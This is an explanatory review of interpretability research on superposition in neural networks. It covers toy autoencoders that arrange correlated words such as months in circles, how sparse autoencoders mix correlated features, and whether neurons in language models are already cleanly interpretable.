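Prieto and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 12 features, one for each month. For each sample they choose a position on a circle, close to one of the months, and features closer to that position are more likely to be active. For a position at angle θ and a feature k at angle φ_k, the log-odds that the feature is active are 5 cos(θ − φ_k) − 2 with the default settings in the paper's appendix. A feature exactly at the chosen position is active 95 per cent of the time, its immediate neighbours 91 per cent, and the feature opposite it 0.1 per cent. About four features are active in each sample, so the features are not sparse.

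The ReLU network's weights formed a circle below six hidden dimensions and antipodal pairs from six to ten. With 12 dimensions, the directions were close to orthogonal and the weights no longer formed a circle.

We can calculate from the default settings why the change comes at about six dimensions. If we ignore the small random shifts around each month, the first two principal components account for about 65 per cent of the variance, the next two together account for 12 per cent, and the other eight account for about 3 per cent each. The table compares the best linear solution with one that stores as many opposite pairs as fit and outputs the mean for the remaining features.

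| Hidden dimensions | Loss of the best linear solution | Loss of antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Six dimensions are just enough for all 12 features to form pairs. Each feature is active on about 36 per cent of samples, so two independent features would be active together on 13 per cent. Features on opposite sides of the circle are active together on only about 0.5 per cent, which makes them very well suited to pairing. At five dimensions the two losses are close, but the trained network still formed a circle, perhaps because a ReLU can also improve the circular arrangement.

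Data whose correlations formed a figure eight or a sphere gave similar results. The ReLU and linear networks had similar Gram matrices when the layer had two or three dimensions, but different ones when it was wider.

### Clusters and months

Prieto and colleagues plotted the words' directions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together when it projects high-dimensional points onto a plane. They used a language model to sort the 4,000 most frequent words into categories and checked the result by hand. With 200 hidden dimensions, words formed distinct clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. Within the science cluster, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had their own region. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them. Two other visualization methods also showed clusters.

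Even words that the network barely represented, with an R² below 0.3, clustered by meaning. The network had placed them along directions they shared with related words but hadn't kept enough information to distinguish them. If a rare chemical term points towards the chemistry cluster, a decoder may detect that the text is about chemistry but not whether it contains that term.

The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and the other months follow the same pattern. PCA gives the same circle when applied to the month columns of the raw data and to the network's 12 month vectors. A trained linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. No two month vectors were orthogonal, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition.

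The circle is only a two-dimensional view of a larger arrangement. Twelve words that can appear in many combinations can't all be recovered this accurately from two numbers, so the month vectors must also differ in other dimensions. Any overlap, however slight, meets the definition. If 12 vectors are nearly orthogonal but neighbours overlap slightly more than the rest, their PCA projection is still a circle. The R² of 0.98 and the circle are therefore compatible with months that have almost a full dimension each.

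The strength of the overlap depends on the layer's width. Prieto and colleagues measured it within two groups of words, the months and the first ten Roman numerals, by taking the square root of the sum of squared overlaps. At small widths both groups had an ordered structure. As the layer grew, the months became almost orthogonal while the Roman numerals kept their ordered structure. The researchers attribute the difference partly to word frequency, since rarer groups receive less capacity.

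Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the circle mathematically for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They started from a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. If the value for two months depends only on the time between them, each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal components are sine and cosine waves that run through the year. When nearby months occur together more often than distant ones, the slowest waves have the most variance. The two slowest are a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions, and Prieto and colleagues' months do rise and fall along a third component.

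Real text fits the assumption fairly well. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) took values from a Wikipedia extract of 17 million words and averaged them over all pairs of months the same distance apart. The averages predicted the values for individual pairs with an R² of 0.87.

When Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from their co-occurrence table, the remaining data still produced a circle of months in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and how often they occur with each month is enough to place that month in the year. The arrangement of a group of features can therefore depend on their correlations with features outside the group.

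### Words that need their context

Interference from other words can help the network reconstruct a word as well as hinder it. Prieto and colleagues tested this with "Beatles". When the input contained only that word, the network barely reconstructed it. On validation samples, which include the surrounding words, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members all had an R² above 0.5. In 81 per cent of the samples that contained "Beatles", the output for it was closer to 1 than when the word was alone.

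"Christmas" is more common and has a longer vector, but on its own it still produced an output of only 0.2. Words such as "December" and "day" raised that output, and interference again helped in 81 per cent of samples. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context helped in every sample, mostly through words such as "barometric".

A negative bias prevents the same context from causing a false reading when the word is absent. "December" raises the output for "Christmas", but when all 12 months are present, their contributions nearly cancel. The bias also makes the output weak when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. A low output can therefore mean either that the word is absent or that it appeared in such a context.

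Prieto and colleagues tested which words a linear decoder could recover in a network with 800 dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition, and the remaining 5,405 of the 10,000 words were in neither group. So most of the words the network could recover still needed filtering. As Shi and colleagues warn, a poor score from a linear decoder doesn't show that a feature is missing from the hidden layer.

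These counts are only limited evidence that correlation helps. The 522 words are fewer than the 800 dimensions, so a linear decoder could have recovered that many even if they were uncorrelated. The threshold also equals the limit of a linear decoder for an independent antipodal pair, so words near it could easily change groups. The context experiments are stronger evidence for constructive interference because they show individual words benefiting from it.

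The balance also depends on how much text each sample covers. Longer blocks had more active words, but fewer principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance. A linear decoder could then reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. A block of 20 records often covers a single subject, so its words are unusually predictable from one another.

Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer to list the words that had appeared so far in a passage. It too clustered words by meaning and arranged the months in a circle, so these arrangements aren't unique to the autoencoder.

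### Circles and maps without correlation

Correlation can't explain every circle. Networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, arrange the numbers in circles even though the training data contain no correlations between them. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of features. A presence-coding feature marks whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature represents a quantity, such as an angle or a latitude, which a linear decoder can recover.

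For addition modulo 113, a network can assign each number a an angle of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do from their sines and cosines, since

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

The sine and the cosine are two value-coding features. Plotting one against the other gives a circle, even if their directions are orthogonal and nothing is in superposition.

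In the other example, Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of cities, drawn from the 1,000 largest in the United States, to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one to the other. No pair appeared more than once, so the data contained no useful correlations between cities. A linear decoder trained on the network's vectors for some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network had learned a map because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to find a direction.

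To check that the networks used these values, the researchers ran two tests. In one, they kept only the directions that carried the values and replaced the rest with their averages. In the other, they removed only the directions that carried the values.

| | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete vectors | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
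| Only the value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The retained directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions but preserved most of the accuracy. In these two tasks, the networks use the circle and the map in their calculations.

Value-coding features don't fit well with the idea that a longer vector means a stronger feature. Doubling the vector for "cat" can mean more evidence of a cat, but doubling a cosine of 0.6 gives 1.2, which isn't the cosine of any angle. Prieto and colleagues suggest that one representation could combine both kinds of feature, so that the vector for a city indicates that the city is present and also encodes its coordinates.

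When features form a recognizable shape, the researchers propose checking whether it matches how often the features are active together. A match suggests that correlation caused the shape, while uncorrelated features suggest that the task did. This check works for their own examples, where they controlled the data, but Karkada and colleagues' results make it harder to apply to real text. The months still formed a circle without any direct co-occurrence between them, so checking only the months would have wrongly ruled out correlation. Karkada and colleagues also found maps in word embeddings, which learn only from co-occurrence, so being able to read coordinates with a linear decoder doesn't show whether the task or the text produced the map. Storan and colleagues similarly distinguish networks trained to perform an operation such as modular addition from networks trained on text whose statistics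 happen to have the same symmetry.

### How this extends the 2022 account

Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated the idea that interference can be useful. They reported in 2022 that networks prefer positive to negative interference between correlated features, that correlated pairs merge when space is short, and that PCA and superposition trade off against each other. They wrote that they wanted to understand this trade-off better. Prieto and colleagues criticize the view that interference is only noise. That view fits the 2022 paper's experiments with independent features better than it fits the paper as a whole.

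The earlier experiments lacked a large set of features with a few shared causes. In text, a subject such as the time of year affects hundreds of words at once. A layer can use a few dimensions for such a subject and still keep the months distinct in other dimensions. Prieto and colleagues mainly add this low-rank structure, a test for it based on linear decoders, and the explanation of why weight decay favours it.

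The researchers acknowledge that BOWS is intentionally simple and doesn't capture the full complexity of a language model's representations. They also lack a complete mathematical account of when constructive interference or filtering dominates. Their comparison of squared weights covers only the two extremes, while the trained networks used a mixture of both. The autoencoder uses the same weights for writing and reading, and they leave separate weights to future work. The autoencoder also has to reproduce every word in its input, whereas a language model needs to keep only what helps it predict the text that follows.

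## Does the same geometry occur in trained language models?

Feature dimensionality is easy to calculate in a toy model because every feature direction is a column of W. A language model has no matrix whose columns are its feature directions, and nobody has a complete list of the features it represents. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalize from their toy models to real networks. To find out, researchers first have to estimate the feature directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

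The estimate of D_i then depends on how many directions the researcher decides to look for. The dimensionalities add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. The residual stream of the language model Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so if an autoencoder learns 32,768 directions, their average dimensionality is at most 0.070. Doubling the number of directions would halve this limit without changing the language model. The overlaps between particular directions are more informative than the average, but correlation between features can distort them.

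### How autoencoders mix correlated features

A sparse autoencoder learns a direction for each of its units, called latents, and a latent's activation sets how much of its direction the reconstruction includes. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and discourages using many latents or large activations. When features are correlated, these goals can favour directions that don't match the true features.

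Suppose every picture shows a circle or a square, coloured red or blue. The two shapes never occur together, and neither do the two colours, so a toy network can store all four features perfectly in two dimensions as two antipodal pairs. If "circle" points right, "square" left, "red" up and "blue" down, a red circle has the hidden vector (a, b), where a is the strength of "circle" and b is the strength of "red".

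An autoencoder with four latents could learn either these four directions or the four diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "red circle". Both choices reconstruct every vector exactly, but a common training penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations. This sum is a + b for the true directions and √2 times the larger of a and b for the diagonals. If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the sums average 1 and 0.94, so the penalty is lower on average for the diagonals.

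When a feature appears alone, the true directions have a lower penalty, because a diagonal pair needs a total activation of √2a instead of a. In this example, the true directions have the lower average penalty when more than about 22 per cent of pictures contain only one feature. What an autoencoder learns therefore depends on which combinations of features occur in the data, even if the network's geometry stays the same.

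Learning combinations isn't always clearly a mistake. If the two strengths are always equal, every hidden vector lies on a diagonal, so nothing in the vectors indicates that shape and colour are separate features.

Autoencoders can also mix features because L0, the average number of latents active on each input, is set wrongly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on artificial data with known features. Their first experiment used five features with orthogonal directions in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40 per cent of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with each other.

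With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five directions perfectly. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, but the autoencoder moved away from it. The latents for the four other features each gained a positive component of the feature they were correlated with. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the latents gained a negative component instead.

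A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that feature 1 is active and has a latent, but the limit on active latents leaves none for feature 0. Feature 0 has strength 1 when active, and the autoencoder's bias supplies feature 0's mean strength, 0.4. If feature 0 is active 70 per cent of the time when feature 1 is, adding 0.3 of feature 0's direction to feature 1's latent reduces the mean squared error on feature 0 from 0.30 to 0.21. If feature 0 is active only 10 per cent of the time when feature 1 is, subtracting 0.3 of that direction reduces the error from 0.18 to 0.09. If the features are uncorrelated, the bias is already the best guess, so adding or subtracting feature 0's direction doesn't help.

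A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations and an average of 11 features active at once. An autoencoder with the correct L0 learned the features exactly. With L0 set to 18, it still learned many correct directions, but with L0 set to 5, every latent mixed several features. At that setting, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that the true directions aren't a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Researchers who choose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction at a given L0 may therefore reject the correct one.

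Mixing makes learned directions overlap even when the network's feature directions are orthogonal. In the experiment with five features, suppose four latents each include 0.3 times the fifth feature's direction and the fifth latent is correct. After we rescale the learned directions to length one, each of the four overlaps with the fifth by 0.29. The four also overlap with each other by 0.08, although their features are uncorrelated and orthogonal. The estimated dimensionalities are 0.75 for the fifth feature and 0.91 for the others, but the true value is 1 for all five.

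In the toy networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on text, words that occurred together had similar directions. An autoencoder with too few active latents could produce the same pattern from orthogonal features, so its error is easy to mistake for a real effect.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a test based on the average size of the overlap between learned directions. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average overlap rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful for classifying text when L0 was near 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so their directions may well contain such mixtures.

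The test is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the right one, because the average overlap often stays nearly flat over a wide range. It also treats overlap as a sign of error, but if a language model represents related features with similar directions, the dictionary with the least overlap isn't necessarily the most accurate.

### Clusters, circles and curves

The best-supported resemblance between toy and real models is that related features have related representations. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found evidence of this in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 without using a sparse autoencoder. Its method describes the activity of a model's neurons as a sum of recurring combinations of neurons. Features with related meanings shared some of these combinations, which formed a hierarchy. The combinations also steered the models' output better than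 autoencoder latents did, so they probably reflect something the models use.

This matches the clusters in the text-trained toy model, but not the antipodal pairs and pentagons of independent features, where the features that shared a dimension were otherwise unrelated.

Circles provide stronger evidence because researchers have tested whether models use them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) grouped similar autoencoder directions and found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The paper also tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Moving a model's internal representation to a different point on the circle changed its answers.

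A simple fractional dimensionality wouldn't show why features form a polygon. If a language model spaced the seven days of the week evenly around a circle and used no other dimensions for them, each day would have a dimensionality of 2/7, the same as if a toy model had stored seven features in a plane. The toy model arranges independent features in a polygon, in arbitrary order, because it has fewer dimensions than features. The days of the week follow calendar order, and their circle is useful for calculating dates and reflects which days occur together in text.

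An autoencoder can also create a polygon by dividing up a smooth circle. If a model represents an angle by a point on a circle, each latent may respond to one arc. Twenty evenly spaced latents would have a dimensionality of 1/10 each, and forty would have 1/20. The fraction would depend on the size of the autoencoder, and the polygon would represent one circular quantity, not twenty or forty features in superposition. The same problem arises with open curves, such as those that represent some numerical quantities in language models, because neighbouring latents overlap along the curve.

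Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a more basic doubt about whether features are directions. Hewitt trained steering vectors, which are added to a model's hidden state to change its output. One steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one.

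In the toy model, lengthening a vector makes its feature stronger, and adding two vectors makes both features present. Hewitt's vectors follow neither rule, but Hewitt trained them to behave this way, so they don't show that the features a model normally uses do the same. Hewitt also accepts that steering and linear decoders often work well. Still, the experiments show that successful steering is weak evidence that a direction represents a single feature, and D_i has no clear meaning unless directions represent single features.

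Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim introduced a more direct test, which moves a model's activations towards a candidate direction and measures how the model responds. The test appears to distinguish feature directions from other directions, and it doesn't depend on how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

### Is an even spread of directions evidence of learning?

Some measurements describe the whole set of directions, so they don't require each one to be correct. The simplest compares the total overlap between directions with the lowest possible value. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that random directions come very close to this minimum. A total near the minimum is therefore not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement, although researchers have sometimes treated it that way.

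They measured the interference left by the best linear readout of each feature. If the readout is scaled so that feature i contributes exactly 1, the squared contributions of all the other features add up to at least 1/τ_i − 1, where τ_i is the leverage score from the earlier discussion of capacity. For n directions in m dimensions, they divide the total by its lowest possible value to get the ratio

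R = m / (n(n − m)) × (Σ 1/τ_i − n).

The leverage scores add up to m when the directions span the space. R therefore has a minimum of 1, when every score is m/n, and increases as the scores become less equal.

Among the toy shapes, R = 1 for thirty antipodal pairs of unit vectors in 30 dimensions, for the hexagon of correlated features, and for the arrangement in which each correlated pair has merged. A triangular bipyramid has R = 1.05, because its three equatorial features have leverage scores of 2/3 and its two polar features have scores of 1/2. Even several copies of the same set of m orthogonal directions have R = 1, although no decoder could distinguish a feature from its copy.

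Borobia and colleagues calculated R for 24 sparse autoencoders trained on language models and for 16 matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M. The columns of these matrices are the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. They rescaled every vector to length one and compared each set with an equal number of random directions in the same dimension.

| Set of directions | R |
|---|---|
| Random directions | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
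| Autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| Autoencoders and neuron output vectors from trained models | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

All 40 sets from trained models were less even than their random counterparts. The middle row compares two sets of autoencoders for the small language model SmolLM2-135M, one using the trained model and the other using a copy with random weights. Both sets used the same training recipe, text and ten layers. In every layer, the autoencoder for the trained model had the higher R, so the training recipe alone doesn't explain the difference.

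Low leverage scores occur where many directions crowd into the same part of the space. We would therefore expect uneven scores if related features cluster, though the scores don't identify which features are close together. The autoencoders could also make the scores uneven by mixing correlated features, and comparison with a random model can't rule this out. The neuron output vectors avoid that problem because they come straight from the model's weights, and their scores were also less even than those of random directions.

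The unevenness varied more with the layer than with the size of the autoencoder. In Qwen3-8B, R was 1.2018 at layer 17 but only 1.0178 at the last layer. In Pythia-160m, R stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the number of learned directions per dimension rose from 5.3 to 85.3. A weakness of these measurements is that they include latents that never become active, whose directions affect R but not the reconstruction.

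### Has anyone found polygons of unrelated features?

Nobody appears to have reported regular polygons or polyhedra of unrelated features in a trained language model. If such shapes were common, some should be easy to notice in a table of overlaps between features. Among 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest overlap between any two would be about 0.13 in absolute value, whereas an antipodal pair has an overlap of −1 and non-adjacent corners of a pentagon have −0.81.

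To find these shapes in a trained language model, researchers would have to keep the signs of the overlaps between directions and check what each direction responds to. They would also have to show that the members of a shape are separate features, not neighbouring stretches of a circle or the same mixture learned several times. For a pentagon, they would need to find five directions that lie in one plane and are nearly orthogonal to all the other directions. Small errors in the estimated directions could easily hide this pattern.

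Language models could use superposition even though researchers haven't reported polygons in them. Guo and colleagues predicted the loss of their large toy networks by treating interference as random noise, without assuming any regular shapes. The features of language are also correlated and differ in frequency and importance, all of which can distort a regular shape.

The training objective also affects the geometry. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks to identify which on-or-off features were active, with twice as many features as dimensions. When they used squared error, R rose from 18.6 in networks with 50 dimensions to 32.3 in those with 400, because some feature vectors were much shorter than others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors more heavily, R stayed at or below 1.0006. Language models are trained to predict text, so there is little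 reason to expect them to reproduce the exact shapes of a network trained to minimize squared error.

### The evidence that neurons are already clean

Interpretability researchers turned to autoencoders partly because neurons seemed too mixed to study directly. In a 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata argues that neurons seemed too mixed partly because the tools for studying them were weak.

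One classic example of superposition was a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in the image network InceptionV1. The network seemed to store a feature for cars across several neurons that detected dogs, for later use. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit in 2019, now reports that no later neuron uses this combination. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

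Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't by itself explain the mixed neurons in the original model.

Cammarata also trained the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests superposition more directly. If crowding causes unrelated features to share neurons, smaller networks should have more neurons that mix unrelated features. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific kinds. This is closer to merging than to the antipodal pairs, because the network keeps what related things have in common and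 loses their differences.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent have functions that aren't yet clear. These figures come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as one function and how weak an activation must be before the researcher ignores it.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether weak activations matter in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied increased the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. They also used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron responds to. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

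Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also switched off neurons to see which ones a model needs to recall a fact. They usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got the fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons without being mixed with unrelated concepts.

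One reply concerns how many neurons a model needs at once. The pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026) applied a similar test to 23 models in a post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token, or piece of text, to limit the increase in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in three other families.

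This result shows that large models are not simple to describe on any one input, even if each neuron is simple to describe. It doesn't measure how many functions a neuron has, and inneratom-ai plan a separate study of Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate.

Another reply is that superposition might be hard to see in strong activations because interference is usually weaker than a real signal. In the best toy pentagon, for example, false readings are at most 0.14. If neurons behaved similarly, their strongest activations would look clean even when their weak ones contained traces of unrelated features. The small increase in loss that Tigges and colleagues found suggests that weak activations contribute little to the model's performance, but it doesn't show whether they are weak signals or noise that does little harm.

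Comparisons between separately trained networks also suggest that some neurons mix features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained toy networks with 64 independent features and 8, 16 or 32 hidden neurons. They applied a ReLU to each hidden neuron, which the original toy model does not do. Networks with different random starting weights put the same features into different neurons, and almost no neuron had a close match in the other network.

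Longon and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on both networks. With 16 or 32 neurons, the learned latents matched much better across networks than the neurons did. They found a similar improvement in the deep layers of image classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers shared features but combined them differently. This is some evidence against completely clean neurons. But it doesn't show that the combined features are unrelated, since Cammarata's neurons could also grow in different directions across training runs.

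### Clean neurons in a crowded space

The strongest reply is that neurons can be clean while features share dimensions in the residual stream. Language models have far more neurons than this stream has dimensions. According to *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records the effects of artificially activating each neuron in a model, Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, 12,288 in each of 36 layers. Its residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain that each neuron adds a fixed vector to this stream, scaled by its activation. These vectors outnumber the dimensions by 108 to 1, so most of them must overlap. Even a single layer has three times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

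Having more neurons than residual stream dimensions doesn't establish superposition. It would if we also knew that every neuron represented a different feature and that later layers needed to read each feature separately. But many neurons could add evidence for the same feature, just as several copies of the same orthogonal directions can outnumber the dimensions without representing anything new. The residual stream might then contain no more features than it has dimensions.

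Later layers probably can't read every neuron separately, because too many are active at once. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token, while its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. If the activations varied independently, 5,376 numbers could not determine them all. The toy model avoids this problem only because few features are active at a time. In a language model, many neurons probably contribute to the same features, and later layers may remove information no longer needed. Counting neurons is therefore not a reliable way to count the features in the residual stream.

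Linsefors gives several reasons to expect superposition only in the residual stream, at least in models whose capacity is nearly full. Compression is needed much more there than in the neuron layers, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Using neurons to correct the resulting errors would probably take up more capacity than it saved. Linsefors also cites results from a method for breaking a model's weights into parts, in which the neuron layers had fewer active parts than neurons. If the neurons had many extra features in superposition, we might expect more parts than neurons.

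Crowding in the residual stream would still affect attempts to understand a model through clean neurons or features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study virtual weights, which measure how strongly a feature in one part of a model directly affects a feature in another part through the residual stream. Because the stream has too few dimensions to keep all the features separate, some virtual weights connect unrelated features.

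Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To identify them, they trained a one-layer language model and measured how much each weight affected the output and whether the effect helped. A large weight can be harmless if the features it connects never occur together, which is also why anticorrelated features can share a dimension in the toy model. Researchers who had earlier studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected that these were interference weights but had no further evidence.
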